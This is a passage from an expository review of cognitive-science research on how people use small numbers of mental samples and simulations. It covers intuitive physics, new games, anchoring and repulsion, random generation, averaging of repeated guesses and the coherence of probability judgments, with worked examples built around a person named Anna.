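where m is the middle of the screen, x is the average end point of the simulated runs, a is the spread of end points that people expect in general, and b is the spread of the runs. If a and b are equal, the estimate is halfway between the simulated end point and the middle. The more the runs disagree, the closer it moves to the middle.

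A model adjusted to each new task may fit every task well without giving evidence of a general ability. Wang, Jedoui and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic simulation supports generalizable intuitive physics*, therefore tested one model on seven kinds of scene, including falling dominoes, objects rolling down slopes and objects dropping into containers. The 350 participants watched videos lasting less than half a second and predicted whether one object would hit a marked area. When the researchers tuned the model's noise on six kinds of scene and tested it on the seventh, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.87 with people's answers. This was as high as when they tuned it on all seven, and close to the 0.94 correlation between two halves of the participants. The model also matched people's answers better than any of the neural networks and feature-based models in the comparison.

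### Imagining a game before playing it

People can also simulate what other people will do. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge and play unfamiliar board games. They designed 121 two-player games related to tic-tac-toe, with different boards and rules. In some, a player could make two moves in one turn, and in others the first player to complete a row lost. More than 1,000 people took part.

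The researchers' model simulates whole games, playing both sides. At each turn, it scores each possible move by how much it helps the player build a row or blocks the opponent. It then picks a move at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. The simulation is "flat" because the scores don't account for how the opponent might reply, and "fast" because the model simulates only a few games. If the first player wins three of six simulated games, loses two and draws one, the model estimates that the game slightly favours the first player.

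In one experiment, 238 people read the rules and estimated the chances of a draw and of a win for the first player, without playing. The model explained 81% of the variation between games in people's average judgments, about as much as the inconsistency between people allows (82%). More sophisticated players were worse models of people:

| How the model chooses moves | Variation explained |
|---|---|
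| One move ahead, with some randomness | 81% |
| About five moves ahead, with a more sophisticated scoring rule | 65% |
| Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in game-playing programs | 60% |
| One move ahead, without randomness | 53% |
| Completely at random | 47% |

About five to seven imagined games best reproduced how much people's judgments differed from one another. This is close to the estimate for block towers, but both estimates assume that the runs are independent.

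Another 302 people played 40 of the games and tic-tac-toe. The one-move model best accounted for their moves in 37 of the 41 games. It did less well in tic-tac-toe, which most people already know, and in some games where completing a row loses. Late in a game, models that looked further ahead did about as well, perhaps because there were fewer moves to consider. All the games involved placing pieces on a grid, so the results don't show how far ahead people look in less familiar kinds of game.

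### Why extreme outcomes come to mind so often

Small samples usually miss rare events, which matters most when the event is a disaster. Suppose riding a motorcycle without a helmet carries a one-in-a-million chance of one. A person would have to imagine almost 700,000 rides to have an even chance of imagining the disaster once. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, propose that people deal with this by simulating extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants. They call this *utility-weighted sampling*. The probability q(o) that an outcome o comes to mind is

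q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o) − ū|,

where p(o) is the outcome's actual probability, u(o) is its utility, ū is the average utility of outcomes in similar situations, and ∝ means "is proportional to". To correct for the distortion, a person gives each imagined outcome a weight of 1/|u(o) − ū| when averaging.

For a choice between two options, the difference between their utilities takes the place of u(o) − ū. Suppose Anna can have $1 for certain or take a gamble with a 10% chance of winning $99 and a 90% chance of losing $1. If each dollar is worth the same to her, the calculation is:

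| Outcome of the gamble | Probability | Compared with the certain $1 | Product, ignoring the sign | Chance of coming to mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins $99 | 0.10 | +$98 | 9.8 | 84.5% |
| Loses $1 | 0.90 | −$2 | 1.8 | 15.5% |

Dividing each difference by its size leaves only its sign, so Anna can count which option did better more often. If she imagines two outcomes, there is a 71.4% chance that both are wins and a 26.2% chance that one is a win and the other a loss, in which case she picks at random. Overall, she takes the gamble 84.5% of the time. Taking it is the better choice because it is worth $9 on average. If she instead imagined two outcomes in proportion to their real probabilities and averaged the amounts, she would take it only 19% of the time.

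The method is better for choosing than for estimating. If Anna imagines two wins, the weighted average puts the gamble's advantage at $98, when it is really $8.

Lieder and colleagues asked people how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and analysed the answers of 78 participants. The more extreme people considered an event, the more they tended to overestimate its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46. They overestimated murder by a factor of 159 but were about right on headaches. However, murders are also much rarer than headaches, and people may overestimate rare events whether or not they are extreme. Better support comes from earlier experiments the researchers cite, in which people remembered extreme outcomes more often than moderate ones that had occurred equally often.

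### Boxes, suitcases and balance beams

Some outcomes are easy to predict but hard to simulate. *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of putting several objects in a box, closing the lid and shaking it. Simulating every collision would take a lot of work, but anyone can see that the objects will still be in the box. Similarly, if an airline loses a locked suitcase and finds it three days later in the wrong city, its owner can be sure that the shirt she packed is still inside, although she has no idea what happened to the suitcase and so has nothing to simulate. In both cases, it is enough to know that things stay in closed containers.

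Davis and colleagues also argue that people make mistakes that a noisy but otherwise correct simulation would not. People are bad at predicting how balance beams will behave, although the physics involved is a simple part of the physics of block towers. Errors in perceiving the beam do not explain their mistakes.

People also commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge colliding balls and towers of blocks. As in the Linda problem, they rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone. Someone who estimated both probabilities from the same simulated runs could not make this error, because every run that contains both events also contains each one. If she ran new simulations for each estimate, she might make the error by chance, but on average she would still rate the combination as no more likely than either event alone.

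Another objection is that simulating a crowded scene would overload people's memory. In experiments by some of the same researchers, people found it hard to keep track of ten objects and often failed to notice when one or two appeared or vanished. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a model in which the simulation guides where a person looks, and the person adds an object to the imagined scene only when it seems likely to matter. The model makes useful predictions while representing only a small subset of the objects. This makes simulation more plausible in crowded scenes, but it does not explain why people do badly with a single balance beam.

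People may not be running simulations even when a physics engine predicts their answers well. Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths (2013), in *Reconciling Intuitive Physics and Newtonian Mechanics*, explained judgments about colliding objects by combining Newton's laws with uncertainty about what people see. As Davis and colleagues point out, the same researchers suggested that people could make such judgments by recalling similar collisions and interpolating between them. That would be much more like Anna's use of remembered days than like a video game. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023) raises the possibility that sufficiently general rules could work in as many situations as simulation does.

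### When do people use rules instead?

People may well use both simulation and other methods. In one experiment that Davis and colleagues describe, people watched a ball bouncing around a table and kept predicting which of two targets it would reach first. A noisy simulation usually fitted their predictions. But when the layout forced the ball to pass one target before reaching the other, people gave the correct answer much earlier than the simulation did.

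Bates, Yildirim and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* that people might also give up on simulation when it takes too much effort. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics*, tested this by asking 42 students how far they would have to tilt various cups before marbles fell out. The students overestimated small angles by about 8 degrees on average and underestimated large ones by about 10.

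Li and colleagues compared a noisy simulation with a heuristic, a simple formula that used the shape of the cup, how full it was, and the size and shape of the marbles. They also built a combined model that simulates tilts up to about 68 degrees and uses the heuristic for larger ones, on the assumption that larger tilts take longer to imagine:

| Model | Correlation with people's answers | Typical error |
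|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.77 | 17.5° |
| Heuristic | 0.73 | 12.1° |
| Simulation, then heuristic | 0.83 | 10.0° |

The combined model fits best, but this is only moderate evidence that people switch. Li and colleagues chose the switching point using the same answers they then tested the model on. People would also overestimate small angles and underestimate large ones if they simulated every tilt and then moved their estimates towards a typical angle, much as the Pong players favoured the middle of the screen. The researchers did not compare their model with one of this kind.

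People can give good and bad answers about the same motion, so difficulty isn't the only thing that matters. In *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains*, Smith, Battaglia and Vul (2018) had people predict the path of a pendulum's weight after someone cuts the string. People were good at placing a bucket to catch the weight and at choosing when to cut the string so that the weight fell into a bucket. A noisy simulation described 28 of the 32 participants better than simpler rules did. But when the same people drew the weight's path, only 6% drew it correctly for all four positions they saw. The researchers conclude that people can use accurate physical knowledge to act but not to reason explicitly.

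So far, simulation is the best explanation of quick predictions about visible objects over the next few seconds, such as where a ball will go or whether a tower will fall. It accounts for many of people's mistakes on these tasks as well as their successes. It also explains first impressions of simple games well. Rules better explain how people reason about closed containers and about situations where they lack most of the details. Mistaken beliefs about physics seem to cause the errors people make with balance beams and drawn paths. Neither noisy simulation nor a rule about containers explains those errors. Davis and colleagues object that nobody has specified in advance which problems people will solve by simulation. Without that, supporters of the theory can explain any failed prediction by saying that people used some other method.

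## How many mental samples do people draw, and are they independent?

People seem to draw only about three to seven mental samples when they judge falling towers or board games. That is too few to estimate a probability precisely, but Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, argue that it can be more than enough to make a choice. People who stop after one or two samples may earn more in the long run than people who draw more, because they have time for more choices.

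### The case for thinking once

Suppose Anna can drive to the airport over a bridge or through a tunnel. Given everything she knows about the traffic, the bridge is faster with probability 0.7. If she could work out that number, she would always take the bridge and be right 70% of the time. Instead, she imagines the traffic once and takes whichever route is faster in her imagination, which is the bridge on 70% of trips. She takes the bridge when it is faster on 49% of trips (0.7 × 0.7) and the tunnel when it is faster on 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so she is right 58% of the time. If she imagines the traffic three times and follows the majority, she is right 61% of the time.

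The second and third samples together raise accuracy by only three percentage points, and they take time. Vul and colleagues therefore compared how much reward a person earns per unit of time with different numbers of samples. In the table below, each sample takes one unit of time, and acting on a choice takes either 10 or 100 units. A right choice earns one point and a wrong choice earns nothing.

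| Samples per choice | Right choices | Points in 1,000 units, if acting takes 10 | Points in 10,000 units, if acting takes 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 58% | 52.7 | 57.4 |
| 3 | 61% | 47.2 | 59.6 |
| 5 | 63% | 42.3 | 60.5 |
| 7 | 65% | 38.2 | 60.7 |
| 9 | 66% | 34.8 | 60.6 |

One sample is best if acting takes 10 times as long as drawing a sample. Seven are best if it takes 100 times as long, although three do almost as well. If sampling took as long as acting, Anna would do best to guess without thinking. If each took a second, she could make 100 guesses in 100 seconds and get about 50 right. Thinking before each choice would leave time for only 50 choices, and she would have to get them all right to do as well.

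Anna doesn't know that the probability is 0.7, so she cannot tell how much another sample would help. Vul and colleagues averaged over all probabilities from 0.5 to 1, treating them as equally likely. On average, one sample gives the right answer 67% of the time, three samples 70% and the full posterior distribution 75%. The first sample gives two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. If a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, one sample is best when acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling.

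The conclusion changes little if people can stop early when their first samples agree. It also often holds for choices among up to 32 options and for decisions about a quantity, such as how hard to throw a ball of paper at a bin. Careful aim makes no difference if the bin is right under the thrower's hand or far below at the foot of a skyscraper. More samples are worth drawing only when the throw is hard but feasible and each sample takes little time or effort.

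Vul and colleagues suggest that a ratio of about ten is realistic for laboratory tasks, because a trial usually lasts a few seconds and considering a possibility might take a few hundred milliseconds. They admit this is speculation. The argument also assumes that people can use the time they save to make more choices of similar value, which may be true for someone doing hundreds of laboratory trials but not for someone deciding whether to have an operation.

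A small sample can easily miss a rare disaster, so it makes sense to draw more samples when more is at stake, and there is some evidence that people do. Vul and colleagues reanalysed 25 experiments in which people repeatedly guessed which of two options would pay. People often choose each option about as frequently as it pays, which is what one sample per choice would produce. In experiments where people could gain more money by always choosing the better option, they came closer to doing so. The correlation between the stakes and the estimated number of samples was 0.61. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that the stakes caused the difference.

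The argument applies more to choices than to probability judgments, which most sampling theories are about. Vul and colleagues themselves think people use many more samples, or the whole posterior distribution, when they judge how likely something is.

### Two remembered cakes

A group's average answer can be close to ideal even when each person considers very little. In a 2006 study, Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a cake would bake in total if it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers closely matched those of an ideal Bayesian who knew the real distribution of baking times. If every participant had calculated the ideal answer, their answers would have been similar, but they were spread out about as widely as the posterior distribution, as if each person had picked one possible baking time from it.

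Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei showed in 2008 that a group could produce these results even if each member relied on about two remembered cases. In their model, someone who remembers cakes that took 30 and 60 minutes answers 60, the shortest remembered time longer than 45. They concluded that a theory in which people use two samples is fundamentally different from one in which they are Bayesian. Vul and colleagues reply that a person who uses two samples can still be approximating Bayesian inference, and that this is sensible given the effort that thinking takes.

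There is also the factual question of whether people know many cases and bring two to mind, or know only two. One answer per person cannot settle this. Several answers from each person help, but they can still be ambiguous. When Vul and colleagues asked people to estimate the price of products such as diamond rings several times, each person's estimates varied much less than estimates from different people. Each person may have reused the prices they first thought of, or people may have had different beliefs from one another about what rings cost.

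An analysis by Noah Goodman and colleagues gives better evidence about how individuals think. More than 100 people learned to sort objects into two categories, then sorted seven test objects. For each object, the share of people who put it in a category almost exactly matched the prediction of a Bayesian model that averaged over every possible sorting rule. But each person's seven answers suggested that he or she had used only one or a few rules instead of averaging over all of them, with more probable rules more common in the group.

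Even so, people may have adopted a rule while learning, rather than drawing one when they had to answer. Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues proposed a theory of this kind in 2014, called "win-stay, lose-sample". A learner draws one hypothesis from the posterior distribution, and the worse new evidence fits it, the more likely the learner is to draw another. In their experiments on learning about causes, groups of adults and preschool children gave each answer roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. But individuals stuck to their earlier answers more than they would have had they drawn a new hypothesis each time. People may therefore use very few samples in total and reuse them for many judgments.

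### Why "almost certain" ranges are too narrow

Small samples can also explain a common form of overconfidence. When people give a range that they are almost certain contains some quantity, such as the population of a country, the true value often lies outside it. Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Patrik Hansson explained this in 2007 with their *naive sampling model*, in which people bring a few values to mind and assume that these are as spread out as all the plausible values.

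If someone draws n independent values from a distribution, they divide it into n + 1 parts, which contain equal probability on average. The range from the lowest value to the highest leaves out the two outer parts, so on average it covers

(n − 1) / (n + 1)

of the distribution. With four values this is 3/5, so a person who offers that range as almost certain will be wrong about 40% of the time. It would take 39 values for the range to cover 95% on average.

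People do much better when they judge the probability that a given range contains the answer. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference in the same way as Juslin and his co-authors. Suppose Anna glimpses a cloud of dots and five possible numbers come to mind. If she is asked how likely it is that there were 23 to 25 dots, she can answer with the share of her five numbers in that range, which is correct on average. But if she is asked for a range that has a 60% chance of being right, she might put her numbers in order and go from the second to the fourth. That range contains three of the five numbers, but on average it covers only a third of the distribution they came from.

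Besides drawing small samples, people may give narrow ranges because wide ones sound uninformative. According to the naive sampling model, though, ranges are too narrow because people can hold only a few values in mind. If so, a better short-term memory should help, but experience should not help much. Hansson, Juslin and Winman tested this in 2008 and found that even extensive practice hardly reduced the overconfidence of people's ranges, and that this overconfidence was related to how much people could hold in short-term memory.

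### Trying to be random

All these calculations assume that mental samples are independent, so that the first thing to come to mind has no effect on the next. One way to check this is to ask people to say random numbers from 1 to 10. They seldom repeat a number, often move to a nearby one, and keep counting up or down for too long. Their answers show *autocorrelation*, meaning that each one depends on the ones before it.

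Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, found the same habits when they asked 20 people to name random heights of British men or women. They compared each person's sequence with shuffled versions of it, which contain the same heights in a random order:

| | People's sequences | Shuffled sequences |
|---|---|---|
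| Repeated the previous height | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Moved to a height one unit away | 22% | 7% |
| Changed direction, up or down | 47% | 65% |
| Average distance between heights | 10.0 cm | 18.4 cm |

The participants were good at producing heights with the right frequencies. Their answers were mostly near the middle when they tried to match real heights, and more evenly spread when they tried to make every height equally likely, although several people still favoured the middle. Sanborn and colleagues describe a similar study in which people's random sequences reflected even fine details of real distributions, such as American football scores.

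Castillo and colleagues think people produce these sequences by *local sampling*, which works like Anna's switching between sun and rain but with small steps. Someone who has just said 170 cm is more likely to say 174 cm next than 190 cm, so successive heights are close together. In the long run, though, she says each height about as often as it occurs.

Small steps alone do not explain why people tend to keep going in one direction. In the middle of the range, a simple local sampler would turn back about half the time, but people turned back only 41% of the time. A sampler with *momentum* carries over part of its previous movement, so after going from 170 to 174 cm, it is more likely to go on to 177 than back to 171. The best model overall had momentum and also ran several linked samplers, some of which explored unlikely heights more freely.

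An older theory holds that people use familiar routines, such as adding one or counting down, and switch routines when their answers start to look too regular. Local sampling best fitted the answers of 14 of the 20 participants when they tried to make all heights equally likely, and of 15 when they tried to match the distribution of real heights. The older theory could not explain how people matched that distribution.

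But the older theory fitted 19 of 20 participants best in a second experiment, in which people learned a row of new syllables and then said them in random order. This was mainly because people rarely repeated a syllable, whereas the local samplers did so too often. Castillo and colleagues object that the comparison favoured the older theory by assuming that people could develop routines for new syllables very quickly. Their objection is fair, but it does not explain why people avoid repetition. When the syllables were in a grid instead of a row, people's steps were no smaller than in shuffled sequences, and in the centre of the grid they turned as often as chance would predict. The evidence for momentum therefore comes from items that people can arrange in a line.

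*Random Generation is What Comes to Mind* (Castillo and four co-authors, 2026) compared sequences that people tried to make random with sequences in which they just said things as they came to mind. Both kinds departed from randomness in almost identical ways. Individuals differed a lot in how strongly each item depended on earlier ones, but people whose items were highly dependent in one task tended to produce highly dependent items in the other. This makes it unlikely that people avoid repetition and take small steps only because they have wrong ideas about what randomness looks like. However, people reported one item after another in both tasks, so the patterns might still come from the reporting rather than from how things come to mind.

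People need time to draw independent samples. In *People Need About Five Seconds to be Random*, Castillo, Leon Villagra and colleagues asked people for random heights and lifespans, and found that they could produce a random sample only every four to five seconds. The interval didn't depend on the pace of the task or on whether people were trying to be random, although it varied widely between individuals. It is much longer than the few hundred milliseconds that Vul and colleagues suggested. If independent samples also take that long when people make ordinary choices, the case for stopping after one sample is stronger.

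### Numbers that attract and numbers that repel

Because each sample depends on the last, an irrelevant number that someone has just considered can affect their answer. Tversky and Kahneman showed people a number that appeared to be random. They asked whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations' members, and then asked for the actual percentage. People's estimates were too close to the number they had been shown, an effect called *anchoring*.

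Research on perception had found the opposite effect, *repulsion*. For example, after people decide which side of a line some dots are moving towards, they overestimate the angle between the line and the dots' direction of movement. The two tasks are nearly the same, since in both people compare something with a given value and then estimate it.

In 2022, Jake Spicer and colleagues studied anchoring and repulsion together in two experiments with 200 adults, which the University of Warwick summarises. Both effects occurred in judgments about knowledge as well as in perception. Which one occurred depended on how far the comparison value was from the truth. When there were 21 to 30 dots on a screen, for instance, a comparison with 25.5 pushed people's estimates away from that number, while a comparison with 75.5 pulled them towards 75.5. The leading theories of each effect could not explain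 the other.

### One process for estimates, choices and confidence

The *Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, the model that Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2023, explains both effects. It assumes that people draw a series of dependent samples and use them for several kinds of answer. Suppose Anna glimpses 24 dots and has to say whether there were more than 25. The model works as follows:

1. She starts near the comparison value, 25, and draws possible numbers of dots by local sampling.
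2. Each number counts as a vote for "yes" or "no". She stops when one answer is ahead by a set margin, such as two votes, and chooses that answer.
3. The time she takes depends on how many samples she draws. Each takes a random time, so if she draws four per second on average, four samples take about one second.
4. Her confidence is the share of samples that support her choice, after adding one imaginary vote to each side. This keeps her from being completely certain after one or two samples.
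5. If she then has to estimate the number of dots, she gives her last sample.

The table shows two possible runs, one with a comparison value of 25 and one with a comparison value of 75:

| Question | Samples | Choice | Confidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Were there more than 25 dots? | 27, 25, 24, 23 | No | 4/6 = 67% | 23 |
| Were there more than 75 dots? | 66, 58 | No | 3/4 = 75% | 58 |

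In the second run, Anna starts at 75 and moves towards the truth, but she stops well short of it because both samples already support "no". Her estimate is far too high, which is anchoring. In the first run, the starting point does little harm because it is close to the truth. But she cannot stop while her samples are evenly balanced around 25, so her final sample tends to be on one side of 25, which produces repulsion.

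The model also explains why people are less confident in answers that take them longer within a task. A slow answer usually means that the samples disagreed. If Anna needs 100 samples to reach a margin of two, the vote is 51 to 49 and her confidence is only 51%. Yet people are more confident when told to be accurate, which also slows them down. The model explains this by having Anna set a larger margin when she has to be accurate. With a margin of four instead of two, her fastest possible answer takes four samples instead of two, but her confidence in it rises from 75% to 83%.

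Autocorrelation also helps explain why wrong answers are often slower than right ones in difficult tasks. With independent samples and equal margins for both answers, right and wrong answers would take the same time on average. When people are in a hurry in easy tasks, wrong answers are often faster. Zhu and colleagues explain these fast errors by assuming that people start with a slight preference for whichever answer was right last time, which sometimes leads them quickly to a mistake.

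If sampling continues from one question to the next, a person's answers should also be related over long periods, and there is good evidence that they are. *The samplr package* describes an experiment by David Gilden and colleagues in which people repeatedly tried to reproduce the length of a sound, and their errors depended on both recent errors and much older ones. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, the Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler produced the same pattern.

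Zhu and colleagues list 22 effects that their model can explain, including seven that it could not explain with independent samples. Few models cover so many kinds of answer. However, the effects were already known, and the researchers mostly tested whether the model predicts their direction, not their size. The model also makes different assumptions for different tasks. It assumes that people choosing between options stop sampling when one option leads by a set margin, but that people judging a probability stop after a fixed number of samples. It also assumes that people correct for the small sample in most probability judgments, but not when judging whether a range contains the answer. Each assumption is reasonable, but together they make the model's success less impressive.

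Autocorrelation also makes it harder to tell how many samples people draw. In the simulations by Zhu and colleagues, about six dependent samples carried as much information as one independent sample. When Vul and colleagues say that one sample may be enough, they mean an independent one, which might take many small steps to produce. Someone whose answers vary as if she had imagined five independent towers might have imagined many more that resembled one another.

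### Imagining the outcomes of a gamble

Nobody can observe mental samples directly, but people can report what they imagine. *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies* (Spicer, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with about 50 people each. Participants saw pairs of gambles, such as a certain £3 and an 80% chance of £4. For each pair, they spent two minutes imagining playing both gambles repeatedly and typing the outcomes, then chose which gamble they would rather play for real.

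People typed about 25 outcomes per gamble and included rare outcomes too often. On the best-fit line for the first experiment, an outcome with a 1% probability made up about 7% of what people typed, and one with an 80% probability made up only about 70%. But the first outcome people typed for each gamble showed no clear bias of this kind.

The amount of money made no detectable difference once the researchers took probability into account. This is evidence against utility-weighted sampling, Lieder and colleagues' theory that extreme outcomes come to mind more often. The evidence is not decisive, because the gambles may not have been extreme enough and participants could not lose money.

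The outcomes were not independent either. In the first experiment, people repeated the previous outcome 57% of the time, compared with 63% for independent draws. When they switched in gambles with more than two outcomes, they preferred outcomes similar in value to the previous one. The average autocorrelation was still no different from that of shuffled sequences, possibly because avoiding repetition and preferring similar values have opposite effects on it.

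The outcomes people typed were related to their choices. In the first experiment, the gambles' descriptions alone predicted 67% of choices, and adding the typed outcomes raised this to 72%. In the second, the figure rose from 78% to 80%. These improvements are small, but they suggest that the outcomes people imagined reveal something about their preferences that the descriptions do not.

The typing may also have changed people's preferences. In the second experiment, participants chose before and after typing, and they took more risks afterwards. The risky gambles often had rare, large prizes, so imagining those prizes too often could have made the gambles more attractive. The experiment had no group that chose twice without typing in between, so it is hard to be sure that typing caused the change.

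If typing changes people's choices, 25 typed outcomes are a poor guide to what people normally imagine. In an earlier study with the same gambles, people took about ten seconds to choose, which leaves time for only a few samples. The first typed outcome may therefore be more informative than the rest. If so, people's usual samples could be close to the true probabilities, and the excess of rare outcomes might appear only when people have to keep imagining more outcomes.

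### Averaging one person's guesses

If people's judgments depend on which samples happen to come to mind, they should be able to improve them by guessing again and taking the average. How much this helps depends on how similar the errors are. If k guesses are equally accurate on average and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, the average of the guesses is as accurate as the average of

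k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent guesses. This number is the *effective sample size*. Five guesses with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 5/3, or about 1.7 independent guesses. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/r, which is two. With a correlation of 0.1, five guesses are worth about 3.6. The same formula applies to repeated answers from a language model, whose errors may also be correlated.

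Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested whether one person's guesses are independent in 2008, with questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. After people answered, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to guess again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. An immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as a guess from another person, and one made three weeks later helped about a third as much.

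The benefit of waiting suggests that a person's guesses are similar partly because they remember and reuse the same samples. In 2010, Kathleen Hourihan and Aaron Benjamin found that even without a delay, people with a smaller working memory gave second guesses that were less similar to their first. If lasting beliefs were the only cause of the similarity, neither time nor memory should matter. But they probably contribute, because even after three weeks, a second guess was much less useful than another person's guess.

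Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig found a way to make second guesses more useful without a delay between guesses. In an experiment published in 2009, they asked people to estimate the dates of historical events. Some participants then had to assume their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a new estimate. Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy more for these people than for those who had simply guessed again. Averaging can help even when the second estimate is worse than the first. If an event happened in 1760 and Anna guesses 1740 and then 1790, her second guess is further off, but the average, 1765, is only five years out.

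## Why do probability judgments from small samples contradict one another?

Probability judgments about related events have to be consistent with one another, and people's often aren't. In the Linda problem, for example, people who rank "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller" commit the *conjunction fallacy*. People also overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones on average, which psychologists call *conservatism*.

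Small samples alone would not make people conservative. If the cases that come to Anna's mind are representative, the fraction of them that were rainy is right on average, even if she thinks of only one. Her errors would cancel out over many judgments, but people's average judgments are still conservative. Something must therefore pull judgments towards the middle of the scale after people sample cases but before they answer. Two theories explain this pull, or *shrinkage*, differently.

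### Misreading or caution?

In the "probability theory plus noise" model, which Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, proposed, people count remembered cases but misread some of them. Suppose it snows on 5% of days, and Anna misreads one remembered day in ten. Of 100 days, she correctly counts 4.5 of the five snowy ones on average, but also counts 9.5 of the 95 others as snowy. Her average answer is 14%. If p is the true probability and d is the chance of misreading a case,

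average judgment = (1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d.

An event with a probability of 95% is judged 86% likely on average, and one with a probability of 50% is still judged 50% likely. A case is equally likely to be misread whether or not the event occurred in it. But when an event is rare, it is absent from most cases, so many more cases can be wrongly counted as the event than wrongly left out.

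In the Bayesian sampler, by contrast, Anna reads her samples correctly but doesn't take a small sample at face value. Before sampling, she has a prior distribution over what the probability might be. Zhu and colleagues use a symmetric one called Beta(b, b). If b is 1, she considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, and if b is smaller, she expects most probabilities to be close to 0 or 1. After she draws N samples, S of which contain the event, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of

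(S + b) / (N + 2b).

This is the same as adding b imaginary cases with the event and b without it. With b = 1 and five remembered days, all rainy, Anna says 6/7, or 86%, instead of 100%. Since S is Np on average, her average judgment is (Np + b)/(N + 2b).

The correction makes her more accurate if her prior is roughly right. If all probabilities are equally common, the typical error with five samples falls from 18 percentage points to 15.

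The two models give the same average judgments when d = b/(N + 2b), because 1 − 2d then equals N/(N + 2b) and the first formula becomes the second. For N = 5 and b = 1, d is 1/7. We therefore cannot tell from Anna's average answers whether she misreads one memory in seven or makes a sensible allowance for having only five.

Neither model can be right about every judgment. Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*, point out that the noise model pulls even the probability that a flying cat made of cheese is outside the house toward 50%. The Bayesian sampler with N = 5 and b = 1 would give the cat 14%. Zhu and colleagues accept that people sometimes reason their way to an answer instead of sampling. Almost everyone asked how likely H₂O is to be water says it is certain.

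### Sums that should equal zero

Shrinkage makes judgments contradict one another in a predictable way. A *probabilistic identity* is a sum of probability judgments about related events that must equal zero if they are coherent. One example is

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

Let A be rain and B be wind, and suppose Anna uses five samples and b = 1:

| Event | True probability | Average judgment |
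|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.3 | (1.5 + 1)/7 = 0.357 |
| Wind without rain | 0.2 | (1 + 1)/7 = 0.286 |
| Rain or wind | 0.5 | (2.5 + 1)/7 = 0.500 |
| First plus second, minus third | 0 | 1/7 = 0.143 |

Each average judgment is (1 − 2d)p + d. The p terms cancel because the true probabilities are coherent, but Anna adds d twice and subtracts it once, so one d is left over.

When an identity adds as many probabilities as it subtracts, the d added to each average judgment cancels out. Suppose it is rainy on 30% of days, windy on 30%, and both on 10%. Anna's judgments of P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) then average 0.357 + 0.357 − 0.214 − 0.500, which is zero. Her judgments of rain and no rain also add up to 1 on average. But if she splits an event into n parts that cannot occur together and judges each part, the total exceeds her judgment of the whole by (n − 1)d on average. People's judgments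 show this excess, and it grows with the number of parts.

These figures are averages over many sets of answers. If Anna draws new samples for every question, the value of the identity in the table will typically differ from zero by about 29 percentage points in any one set, mostly by chance. Without the correction, it would average exactly zero but typically differ from zero by 35 points. Zhu and colleagues describe the Bayesian sampler as trading coherence for accuracy. That is true of averages, but in this example the correction also makes a single set of answers more coherent.

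Costello and Watts tested the identities by asking people about the weather on a random day in Ireland. In their first experiment, 83 people judged 12 pairs of events such as "cloudy" and "cold". They committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases, yet the identity with two plus and two minus signs averaged only 0.66 on a scale of 100. In the second experiment, with 66 people and nine pairs, the researchers also tested six identities with more plus signs than minus signs. Four should have averaged d and the other two 2d. The four averages were close together, and the other two were almost exactly twice as large.

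The balanced identities held less well in the second experiment, where one averaged −3.9 and another 3.8. Costello and Watts reported a combined average of −0.01, which is close to zero because the two deviations nearly cancel. A later version of their model, which assumes more misreading for combined events, allows for small deviations.

Rules of thumb can produce errors that cancel just as neatly, contrary to what Costello and Watts argue. Suppose people judge "rain and wind" by averaging their judgments of rain and wind, with two-thirds of the weight on the lower one, and judge "rain or wind" with the weights reversed. The two averages add up to the judgment of rain plus the judgment of wind, as probability theory requires. A better argument against averaging is that it puts "A and B" above the less likely event almost every time, whereas for some pairs people rarely make this mistake.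 The noisy version of the averaging theory also predicts that people with noisier judgments commit fewer fallacies. Costello and Watts found that they commit more, but they estimated each person's noise partly from the same judgments of combined events, so some of that correlation is automatic.

### How "A and B" overtakes A

The simplest cause of a conjunction error is chance. Suppose the probability of wind is 0.3 and the probability of wind and snow together is 0.2. If Anna draws five samples for each question, she will count more cases of wind and snow than of wind 23% of the time, and equal numbers 27% of the time. This error is more frequent when the two probabilities are closer. That matches the finding that people make the error most when one event is unlikely, the other is likely, and the two tend to occur together.

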